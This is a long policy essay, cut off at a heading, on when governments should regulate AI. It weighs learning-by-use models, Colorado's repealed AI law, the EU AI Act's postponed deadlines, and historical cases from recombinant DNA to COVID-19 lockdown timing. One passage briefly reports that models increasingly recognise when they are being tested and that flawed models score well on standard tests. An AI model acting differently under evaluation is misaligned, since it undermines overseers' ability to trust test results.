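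Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and a payoff in the second period counts for 0.9 as much as one in the first. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from Gans. Without learning, AI is worth adopting only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. At 27 percent, full adoption loses 0.08 in the first period, but it also shows for certain whether AI is harmful. There is a 73 percent chance that it is not, which makes the second period worth 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66. Society should therefore adopt AI fully and accept the small expected loss as the price of finding out. This remains true up to a probability of about 39 percent. (Gans's January 2024 draft gives a higher limit because of a sign error in rearranging the condition.)

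If nobody can reverse adoption, learning is worth less because society cannot act on everything it learns. At a probability of 20 percent, society should adopt AI to about 69 percent of the full extent and wait for news before going further. At a probability of 27 percent, it should adopt to about 45 percent. Irreversibility makes an optimist slow down, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but a pessimist who would otherwise have adopted nothing may now adopt some AI in order to learn.

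The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, where the test resembles real use, but less well when AI changes how people behave. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have broad effects once millions of people use it.

Bengio and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They cite an experiment in which language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet these models did about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones. In another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often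 recognise when they are being tested.

But learning through use is a bad way to find out about a catastrophe. In the illustration, society loses at most 4 by learning this way. If the damage were 100 times the benefit, society should adopt AI only when the probability of harm is below about 1.9 percent, compared with 1 percent if it could learn nothing, so the chance to learn would be worth very little. Nobody should release a model to find out whether it can help a terrorist make a pathogen. Laboratory tests for such dangers may be unreliable but still much better than learning through use.

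Gans also considers investments that work like insurance by reducing the damage if it occurs, such as social security, education, cybersecurity and faster regulators. Where adoption is reversible and people learn by using AI, this insurance weakens the case for adopting AI in order to learn, because it makes finding out about the harm early less important.

Gans assumes a single planner and leaves out companies' own decisions. He also leaves out the concern that AI will concentrate economic and political power, because it is unclear whether tests or experience would reveal this in time to guide policy. This omission matters for the economic argument about preparing too late, because concentrated power seemed the hardest economic harm to reverse.

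### Learning both ways at once

People can learn about AI both by using it and by waiting, and detecting some harms requires both. A side effect may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for several years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, an AI company decides how far to expand a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society, and it can never scale back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

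The regulator could use taxes, a fixed cap or many other, more complicated schemes. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which sets the largest scale the company may reach by each date. The regulator raises the limit faster after good news and more slowly after bad news. Below the limit, the company pays nothing and faces no other restrictions.

They prove that, within the model, no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's. Intuitively, if a company that likes risk chooses to stay below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to be able to stop later, and a more cautious public would also want it to stay below. If the company wants to exceed the limit, its judgement cannot be trusted to serve society, and the limit stops it.

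Other policies can offer the same guarantee, but the speed limit is the only one the government would never have reason to abandon. This is valuable because companies and governments in this field both drop commitments. But the proof assumes that the government keeps pursuing society's interest. A new government with different aims, or one swayed by a company's lobbyists, might still abandon the limit.

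Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower expansion gives time to reduce the danger, for instance through safety research or new laws. This reason for waiting does not depend on learning, but it requires someone to do the work. If nobody builds an institution during the pause, the government is no better prepared at the end.

The limit is hard to choose because the regulator must first work out how fast society would want to go, which depends on the same unknown probabilities and damages. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Scale would also be hard to measure, since developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers as well as when they train it.

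They think the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months "seems premature" in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. That is a fair description of what happened, but it does not show that signing the letter was a mistake at the time. If a danger has a 20 percent probability and waiting would lose half of H, acting is the better choice in the illustration above, yet four times out of five it will later seem premature. A sensible policy against unlikely disasters and an overly cautious one would both produce a record of false alarms, so hindsight about one case cannot distinguish them.

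### Rival countries

None of the three models includes a second government. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it, especially if they think others are not taking similar steps. As Cochrane's point about China implied, a country that acts alone may lose benefits and still face danger from abroad, so a unilateral rule has to meet a higher threshold.

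A country can also learn from its rivals. If AI reaches hospitals in one country first, every other country can watch what happens. A small country might therefore lose little by waiting and still learn a lot, provided that the harm stays where it started. Gans notes that such spillovers usually lead to too little learning overall, since each country bears the burden of its own experiment but shares the results with everyone. An engineered pathogen or a stolen model would not stay in one country, so watching from a distance would offer little protection.

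An international agreement could deal with the first problem, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it is slow to negotiate and reduces experimentation with different rules. If every country adopts the same policy at the same time, none can see how a different one would have worked.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this same choice, without the mathematics, as the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma arises because AI's abilities change quickly while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. In the terms of the illustration, acting early may waste K1, leave behind a share of K2 and prevent less than H, while waiting may lose a large share of H.

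The report makes no policy recommendations, but its account of why evidence is scarce helps show when waiting would produce more. Some gaps are scientific, such as researchers' inability to reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer or predict which behaviours will emerge from training. Waiting may help here because people are working on these problems, although the models they study keep changing.

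Other gaps exist because companies know things that governments do not, such as what data they used, what problems arose in development and how their models did in internal tests. Much of this is commercially valuable, and companies will not reveal it just because time passes. A legislature that waits five years without requiring disclosure may know little more about it than it does now. It would learn more while waiting if it imposed reporting duties like those that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks for. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but that these are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

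The pacing problem weakens the case for waiting, because good evidence may go out of date while a legislature is still drafting the law. If each new model raises a new question, the legislature may never know enough. The illustration overstates the benefit of waiting because it assumes that the truth comes out at the end of one period.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, tries to design a way for public institutions to govern AI without a forecast. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI progress to 2030 without assigning them probabilities, and Xavier wants public institutions to adopt arrangements that would work in any of them. The institutions would classify each use of AI partly by how easily they could reverse a mistake, set conditions in advance for tightening or suspending its use, and review incidents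 and near misses every three or six months. He has not tested the framework. Its frequent reviews would help a government correct sooner for preparing too early or too late, but they would also need staff who understand what they are reviewing.

AI companies have already faced a small version of this dilemma. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, without waiting for proof of the danger. The safeguards had some drawbacks, but the companies could relax them later. Very little evidence is needed to justify a precaution that has minor drawbacks and is easy to withdraw, if the harm it guards against would be serious and irreparable. Failing to rule out the danger may be enough. A moratorium on the models would have needed much stronger evidence.

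## Whether premature rules can be undone

AI companies could relax their precautions against biological weapons without anyone's permission, but a legislature that regrets a law needs a majority to repeal it, and by then other people may rely on the law. Winter and Bullock warn that a government may find it hard to change course once it has chosen a way to regulate. Yet parliaments amend and repeal laws every year. How early a government should act depends partly on how hard its rules are to undo, since a rule that it can easily withdraw is worth passing at a lower probability of danger.

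People can easily misjudge how hard even a single law will be to undo. After several attempts to change Colorado's AI law had failed, the lawyer Michael Simon, writing about the legislature's August 2025 special session in *Colorado’s AI Act*, called the law "remarkably difficult to undo". The legislature repealed it less than nine months after that session.

### How rules take root

Lawyers, auditors and consultants earn money by helping companies comply with rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, independent bodies will check some high-risk products before companies can sell them. Once these bodies have hired the experts and obtained the official approval they need, they would be worse off if the rules were repealed. Companies that have already paid to comply may also want newcomers to face the same expense.

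Agencies also gain a stake in keeping the rules they enforce. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act would give more power to the Commission's own AI Office. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the office would need 53 more staff, though national regulators would otherwise need at least 117. The change may well save money overall, but it would leave a larger central agency with an interest in keeping the law.

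Laws also come to depend on one another, much as technologies do in Collingridge's account. In the same package, the Commission proposed repealing most of a 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. Newer laws covered the same issues, and hardly anyone had complained under the 2019 regulation by 2023. But the Commission wanted a transition lasting until 2032 because other laws refer to the regulation.

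Winning back lost investment can be harder than winning the legislative majority needed to repeal a rule. If a rule drives an industry abroad, repeal does not bring back its factories or the engineers who retrained for other work.

Lawmakers can make a rule easier to reverse by setting a distant start date, letting an agency update the details, or having the law expire unless they renew it. The people who would have to pay for a rule also have a strong reason to lobby against it, as they did in Colorado.

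### Colorado's repeal

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, in May 2024. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a home, to guard against discrimination from 1 February 2026. Polis signed it with reservations, and a month later he, the attorney general and the law's sponsors called for changes.

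A bill to amend the law failed in 2025, and Representative Brianna Titone, one of the sponsors, blocked a delay with a filibuster. Polis then put the law on the agenda of the August special session. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence one of the four competing bills. Negotiations collapsed over how far developers and users of AI should be liable for discrimination, and the legislature changed only the start date, to 30 June 2026. Simon saw this as a defeat for the industry and expected wholesale changes to become practically impossible as the new date approached.

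Events in 2026 proved him wrong. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). A bipartisan committee had meanwhile recommended a replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the committee to wider worries about overregulation, which also lay behind the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the European Union's plans to delay its own Act. After two years of failed negotiation, the replacement, SB 26-189, reached the Senate on 1 May and became law on 14 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

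The new law drops companies' duties to prevent discrimination and to assess the impact of their systems, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Companies must still tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, describe its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them, and offer a human review on request. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before taking action. That requirement then expires without another vote, which will make enforcement stricter.

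The known public costs of the reversal are small. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports that Colorado's budget director had estimated that complying with the original law would cost the state $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and that Polis put it as high as $6 million. The state avoided most of that. But Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) notes that the state's technology office had already begun to catalogue AI systems and evaluate their risks. The courts had also asked for seven posts, because they thought the law covered software that scores people on probation, and had received funding for half a post. The replacement law needed $46,190 and 0.4 of a post in its first year, according to the Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026). That figure covers only new funding, so subtracting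 it from the earlier estimates would overstate the saving.

Private costs are harder to see. Simon had advised businesses to continue their impact assessments and risk-management programmes, since the legislature had changed only the start date. Companies that followed this sensible advice paid for assessments that Colorado no longer requires, though a list of the systems they use will still help them comply. If the original law would have worked, consumers lost too, because they will have had no protection under either law for eleven months after the first start date and will have less under the new law than the original would have given them.

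The delayed start of Colorado's original law gave legislators time to change their minds before it bound anyone, though some effort was wasted, mostly on preparation. But the law never took effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) points out, so its repeal is weak evidence of how easily a government can remove a rule that people have lived under for years.

It also burdened companies that could afford lobbyists. A rule that prevents a start-up from forming, or delays a drug for patients who don't know it might exist, faces no comparable opposition. Legislatures may find it easiest to repeal rules that hurt organised industries, even if other rules do more harm. Rules that protect those industries from competition are likely to last longer.

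### Europe's postponement

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act mainly regulated particular uses of AI. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Models that take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train face extra duties because the Act presumes that they pose a systemic risk.

Anton Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that this addition replaced one mistaken guess with another. Developers soon stopped relying on training alone to improve their models, which made a threshold for training less informative. Legislators then relied on a code of practice to adjust the duties. But the Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, so this mistake should be relatively easy to fix.

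The start dates were written into the Act itself, and changing those did take a new law. By late 2025 the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were unfinished, and the authorities that were to enforce the rules were also behind schedule. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates, which Cooley compares with the old ones:

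| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
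| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had wanted something closer to a trigger rule, in which the high-risk duties would begin once standards and guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The adopted law has fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, but if the standards are late again, only another law can change the dates. Garrigues describes the change, published on 24 July 2026, as coming "at the very last minute". It took effect six days before the original deadline, so if it had failed, a company that had waited for certainty would have had almost no time to comply.

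The Commission estimated that the delay would save companies between €68 million and €204 million a year. It began with its original estimate of the cost of the high-risk rules, at most €100 million to €500 million a year plus €100 million for verification. It then assumed that complying without finished standards would cost 34 percent more, a figure from a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI. About 60 percent of respondents gave an estimate, and the average appears to count the other 40 percent as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57 percent. But companies have a reason to exaggerate the cost of rules they would have to pay for.

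The estimate excludes what people lose during the delay. The Commission acknowledges that the delay could postpone better protection of fundamental rights, but considers this proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely costly. The Jacques Delors Centre calls the savings estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that several changes could add legal uncertainty.

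Part of the loss could also outlast the delay. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years. Frequent software updates should limit this, but companies will also have a reason to avoid large changes.

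The revision did soften one duty already in force. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough. Parliament and the member states had added this duty to the original Act, and the Commission's impact assessment never covered it. The Commission later guessed that it cost about 222,750 companies an average of €1,000 each a year, or €223 million in total, more than the highest estimate for the delay. It proposed moving the responsibility to governments. Lawmakers kept a duty on companies but required them only to take measures that support their employees' understanding, not to guarantee any particular level.

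They also refused to abolish the requirement that companies register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules, and only simplified the procedure. Abolishing the requirement would have saved little, at most about €148,500 a year across the whole Union. They also added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The European Union moved a deadline and weakened a duty within about eight months of a proposal. It has not repealed its rules for high-risk AI, and some companies had already spent money preparing for the original deadline. The delay is better evidence that governments weren't ready to apply the rules than that the rules were wrong. The EU could have avoided much of the waste by putting the standards and authorities in place first.

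### Recombinant DNA and home taping

Supporters of early rules can cite the experience of biologists in the 1970s with more confidence. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared such work could create new germs. Scientists discussed the danger at Asilomar in California the next year. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned six kinds of experiment and required one of four levels of physical containment for the rest, depending on the risk.

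The NIH relaxed these rules in January 1979, about two and a half years later, and again in the following years. By then researchers had evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Government scientists had also put DNA from a mouse virus into such bacteria and found that they posed little danger to mice. The guidelines allowed this work under strict containment, so they avoided the problem prof serious describes, in which a rule prevents the experiments that could show it is unnecessary.

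The NIH could change its recombinant DNA guidelines without Congress because they were conditions on its grants. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to put controls into law, but none passed. The scientists who had asked for caution also bore most of the inconvenience, so they had the knowledge and the motive to seek changes. AI companies have the same motive, but if they were wrong about which rules to loosen, people outside the companies would bear much of the harm.

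The rules still hindered research. They required such strict containment that in 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert travelled to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to clone the human insulin gene. The attempt failed because rat DNA contaminated the samples. A rival team working with the company Genentech used chemically synthesised DNA, which the American guidelines did not cover, and produced human insulin in bacteria that summer. American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. A loophole therefore reduced the harm from the false alarm, and the quick relaxation of the rules may have mattered less.

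The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Winter and Bullock use as a warning, had the opposite history. Record companies feared that people would make endless perfect digital copies. The law required digital recorders to block copies of copies, and imposed a royalty of 2 percent on recorders, generally between $1 and $8 each, and 3 percent on blank media. But it left out general-purpose computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player that took its songs from a computer's hard drive.

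Congress has never repealed the law. In 2014 the organisation that collects royalties for musicians and record companies sued Ford and General Motors over cars that could copy CDs to a hard drive, seeking up to $2,500 per device. It finally lost in 2020. The case shows that a group with a small stake can keep trying to use a rule long after technology has overtaken it. Yet a rule that is hard to repeal can also be nearly harmless. The carmakers had to pay legal bills, but most people who copied music used other technology, and the law didn't stop them from using MP3 players.

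### Nuclear power and modified crops

Cochrane's examples of rules that shut off a technology for a generation are more serious. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that the 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered no more for three decades.

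Changing safety rules contributed to the decline in nuclear construction by forcing engineers to redesign plants while they were being built. But after the 1973 oil shock, electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made long projects more expensive. France built most of its reactors in the same period and now gets roughly two-thirds of its electricity from them, so having a nuclear regulator does not by itself stop construction.

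Nuclear power is also an odd example of acting too early, because many of the costly American rules came after reactors were already running, and regulators tightened them further after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The case is better evidence that rules can accumulate, and that an industry may take decades to recover from a long pause. When construction began on two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013, American companies had little recent experience of building them. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a total cost of roughly $35 billion against an expected $14 billion. Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing, but faster licensing does not fix a shortage of experienced workers such as welders.

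Europe's experience with genetically modified crops fits the argument about early rules more closely. The European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. The moratorium had formally ended by then, but approvals for cultivation remained rare. In 2023 European farmers grew roughly 50,000 hectares of modified maize, nearly all of it in Spain, compared with about 200 million hectares of modified crops worldwide.

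Investment had also left Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing genetically modified crops solely for the European market. The laboratories that moved would not have returned automatically if the EU had changed its policy the next year.

Yet many European voters opposed these crops, and 17 countries opted out of growing them when the Union allowed it in 2015. A law that lasts because voters support it is not stuck in the same sense as one that lasts because an agency or an industry protects it. The Union also kept importing modified soybeans and maize for animal feed, so European consumers kept some of the benefits. In December 2025, more than 27 years after the moratorium began, the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to loosen the rules for many gene-edited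 plants.

### The ratchet and the choice of examples

Either side can find support by choosing among these cases. Opponents of early rules remember nuclear power, where the loss was visible, while few people have reason to remember a guideline that a funding agency quietly relaxed. Supporters can cite recombinant DNA, but its rules came from unusually cooperative scientists.

The historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows during wars and economic crises and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would otherwise have been. In 1961, Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had described a similar pattern in British public spending. Higgs added that emergencies change what people think government may properly do, so an old power is easier to revive even after a legislature has ended it.

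The United States reversed about 88 percent of its increase in federal spending from the First World War. Spending rose from $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then fell to $2.9 billion by 1927. That was still about four times the prewar level, or about two and a half times after inflation. Much of the difference was interest on war debt and payments to veterans, which were obligations rather than powers that officials had refused to give up. The government also returned the railways to their owners in 1920, a little over two years after taking control of them.

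The ratchet is therefore a tendency with many exceptions. It also concerns emergencies, and Colorado passed its AI law without one. A rule passed after an AI disaster would probably be harder to repeal, because repealing it would look like forgetting the victims.

Evidence from the United States suggests that new government agencies are far from permanent. David Lewis's 2002 study followed federal agencies created after 1946 and found that 62 percent had disappeared by 1997. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman had found a much higher survival rate in 1976, when he traced 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, were still there fifty years later. But his sample included many organisations that had already survived their early years, when the risk of abolition is higher. The two studies also covered different periods and types of agency.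 Even when an agency is abolished, its rules may survive because another agency can take them over.

Nobody has a comparable sample of premature technology rules. To build one, researchers would have to decide which rules were premature without looking at how long they lasted, and include those that disappeared before anyone noticed them. Until then, the cases can show how rules persist or are reversed, but not how often each happens.

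### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Deadlock normally leaves an old law in place, but under a sunset clause it causes the law to lapse.

Colorado passed the first American state law requiring sunset reviews of agencies in 1976, and about 35 states followed within five years. The results have been modest. Since 1977 Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright after these reviews and transferred the work of several dozen more to other bodies. But it has carried out several hundred reviews, so most agencies survived, often with changes. An agency's staff and clients will speak for it during a review, while the taxpayers who might save a few cents each usually don't take part.

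Laws with expiry dates have a mixed record of ending on time. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators new powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It briefly extended them, then made 14 permanent and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. But the ban on certain semi-automatic weapons that Congress passed in 1994 ended on schedule ten years later, because supporters could not get it renewed. Britain's 1974 terrorism law was meant to be temporary, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until permanent legislation took over in 2000.

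These examples suggest that a sunset clause ends a law only if its supporters have become too weak to renew it. The clause does not ensure that lawmakers judge the evidence well. It may help bad laws pass, since legislators with doubts can tell themselves that the measure is temporary. An AI law could also expire just as the danger was increasing and the legislature was deadlocked. A review of the evidence a year before expiry, by people who do not work for the agency or the industry, would help lawmakers judge the evidence but would not break a deadlock.

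### What repeal leaves behind

The cases suggest that the most useful way to make a rule easier to reverse is to delay its start date long enough for lawmakers to reconsider before companies reorganise around it. Once the rule is in force, an agency should be able to change technical details, such as computing thresholds, without a new statute. The agency must be able to loosen requirements as well as tighten them, or companies will expect every update to add a burden.

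A premature rule is also easier to undo if it allows research that could show it is unnecessary, and if the people it harms can object. It is harder to represent people who would have started a company or received a treatment without the rule. An agency could regularly publish estimates of what a rule prevents, but these would be guesses, and the agency would have an interest in keeping them low.

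An expiry date is most useful for a broad restriction that might otherwise stay in force through inertia. It is less suitable for a rule that companies must design expensive equipment to meet, because they need to know whether the rule will still apply when the equipment is ready.

None of these features reverses the losses from the years before repeal. Suppose an industry would have grown by 10 percent a year, but a rule halts its growth for five years. If the legislature then repeals the rule and growth resumes at 10 percent, the industry will always be about 38 percent smaller than it would have been without the rule. It might catch up by copying foreign competitors, but that would not help patients who needed its products during those five years.

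How long a rule lasts before repeal therefore matters, as well as how easily it can be repealed. In the earlier illustration, where waiting would let half of the harm occur, a rule that had no effects after repeal would be worth passing if the probability of danger were above 2 percent. If the rule cost ten times as much before lawmakers discovered that the danger was a false alarm, the threshold would be 20 percent.

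## Whether a late start can be made good

Patients who miss a drug because a rule came too early cannot get the lost years back, and neither can some of the people a late government fails to protect. But a late government can repair other kinds of damage almost completely. The share it loses by waiting, r in the earlier illustration, therefore depends on the kind of harm.

### What a later government can repair

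Lost income is the easiest harm to make good. If a worker loses $20,000 this year and the government pays her the same amount next year with interest, she is about as well off as before, unless she has lost her home in the meantime. But a government that starts late may not be able to raise the money, which is why Korinek and Lockwood want governments to preserve their fiscal capacity.

Money replaces only part of what workers lose when a career ends. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs at shrinking firms, mostly in the early 1980s. They reported in 1993 that more than five years after losing their jobs, these workers still earned about 25 percent less. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that losing such a job in a mass layoff costs American men 1.4 years of their earlier earnings if unemployment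 is below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it is above 8 percent. Losses also vary by country. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues compared seven European countries in 2023 and found losses about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden. Denmark combines easy dismissal with generous benefits and retraining. None of this research covers AI, which could also change the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

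Nobody can recall model weights once strangers have copied them. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company had begun sharing them with approved researchers, and Meta never got the copies back. But people disagree about whether the danger lasts as long as the copies do. The resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend works well against a model that finds flaws in software, because engineers can fix the flaws, but less well against a model that explains how to make a pathogen, because the instructions stay just as dangerous when better models appear.

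It is less clear that concentrated power would be permanent. Standard Oil controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining by around 1880, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, so its dominance could be reversed, but this took three decades. People who expect AI to be different argue that rulers and owners have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI could replace them all. No past case can confirm or refute this. The argument is a good reason for concern, but it does not make concentrated power as clearly permanent as copied weights.

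Societies usually recover from even terrible epidemics, although the dead cannot be compensated. Extinction would leave nobody to recover. The dispute is about how likely extinction is and whether people could stop such a disaster once it had begun. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think humanity will essentially have lost as soon as a hostile superintelligence exists. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any system would gain so much power so suddenly.

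### What a week cost in March 2020

Early in the COVID-19 epidemic, even a short delay could greatly increase the number of cases. *Association of Mobile Phone Location Data Indications of Travel and Stay-at-Home Mandates* estimates that confirmed cases in the median US state doubled every 2.6 days before stay-at-home orders. At that rate, 1,000 cases become about 6,500 after a week and about 42,000 after two. If a government's measures work equally well whenever they start, a one-week delay also means about six and a half times as many cases on each day after they start. Starting a week earlier would then prevent about 85 percent of those cases.

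Johns Hopkins NCRC's *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* reviews a 2020 preprint in which three epidemiologists at Columbia University made a far more detailed estimate. They used data on people's movements to model how the virus spread within and between 3,142 counties, and fitted the model to the cases and deaths that counties reported up to 3 May 2020. They then reran it as if the fall in transmission that began on 15 March had begun a week earlier. In that run, the country had 56.5 percent fewer reported cases and 54 percent (about 35,000) fewer deaths, with a 95 percent interval of 28,000 to 42,000. Deaths in the New York area, where the epidemic was worst, were 86 percent lower. Starting two weeks earlier would have reduced national deaths by more than 80 percent.

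The reviewers at Johns Hopkins doubted that people would have stayed at home as readily a week earlier, when the threat seemed smaller. They also noted that in the model, every change in behaviour results from government measures, although some people chose to stay at home. The count stops on 3 May, so some of the deaths avoided in the model might only have been delayed.

British estimates support the same conclusion. In the simulations in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, England would have had 74 percent fewer confirmed cases by June if it had locked down one week earlier, and 93 percent fewer if it had locked down two weeks earlier. Both figures imply that cases were doubling about every 3.6 days. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) estimates that the final week of delay led to approximately 23,000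 deaths in England during the first wave.

The statistics regulator complained about that number. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) told the Inquiry that its summary was too confident in saying that modelling had "established" the figure. He added that in the model both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March came a week earlier, so the figure measures the combined effect of moving both. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded the point about wording but stood by the finding, which he said rested on all the evidence.

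Some research finds smaller effects. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compared regions that acted at different times and found that timing changed how long cases and deaths took to peak by only about one day, though the regions that acted last took much longer. It measured the time to peak, not the number of deaths, so it does not directly contradict the models.

Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, question whether the lockdowns were worth it. They suppose that British measures saved at most 3 million years of life and cost £1 trillion in borrowing and lost activity. That is about £330,000 per year of life, whereas the health service usually pays no more than £30,000 for a drug that saves a year of life. They also stress that the response did lasting harm, including lost schooling and delayed medical care.

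If they are right, Britain should have done less, but not necessarily later. The Inquiry concluded that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. A government that acts late may therefore suffer more damage and also need harsher measures. The earlier illustration left this out, because its rule cost the same whenever the legislature passed it. Doubling the cost of a late rule from 10 to 20 would lower the threshold for passing a hard-to-undo rule immediately from 52.6 to 34.5 percent, even if waiting allowed only a tenth of the harm that an early rule would prevent.

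*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* adds that when an epidemic grows this quickly, there is effectively no time to learn about the disease before deciding. This removes most of the reason to wait and learn more.

### Where AI differs from a virus

In an epidemic, each infection causes further infections, and a fairly predictable share of them end in death. Some quantities in AI also grow exponentially, such as the computing power that developers use for training, but the harm need not grow with them. Doubling computing power does not put twice as many people out of work. How fast employers adopt a model depends on their budgets, managers and contracts, which may slow its effects for years.

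The harm from a delay also depends on how fast the problem grows. If AI-related job losses doubled every year, a government that waited a week would face only 1.3 percent more of them. It would have to wait about 2.7 years to face the sixfold increase that COVID-19 produced in a week. Even that is not long for a legislature, as Colorado's two years of failed negotiation show.

In March 2020, governments knew what the danger was, could count its victims daily, and had a remedy that people had used against plagues for centuries. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close AI is to causing a catastrophe, or a tested remedy. Some losses from AI also do not grow gradually. A government may lose nothing by waiting while a dangerous model is unpublished, but once the developer publishes it, the government is about as powerless to recall it a day later as a year later.

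The closest computing parallel to an epidemic is the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. A graduate student released it in 1988. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), it brought down a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours. Nobody had planned for such an event, but the American military's research agency founded the first computer emergency response team within weeks, and the internet recovered.

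### Catching up quickly

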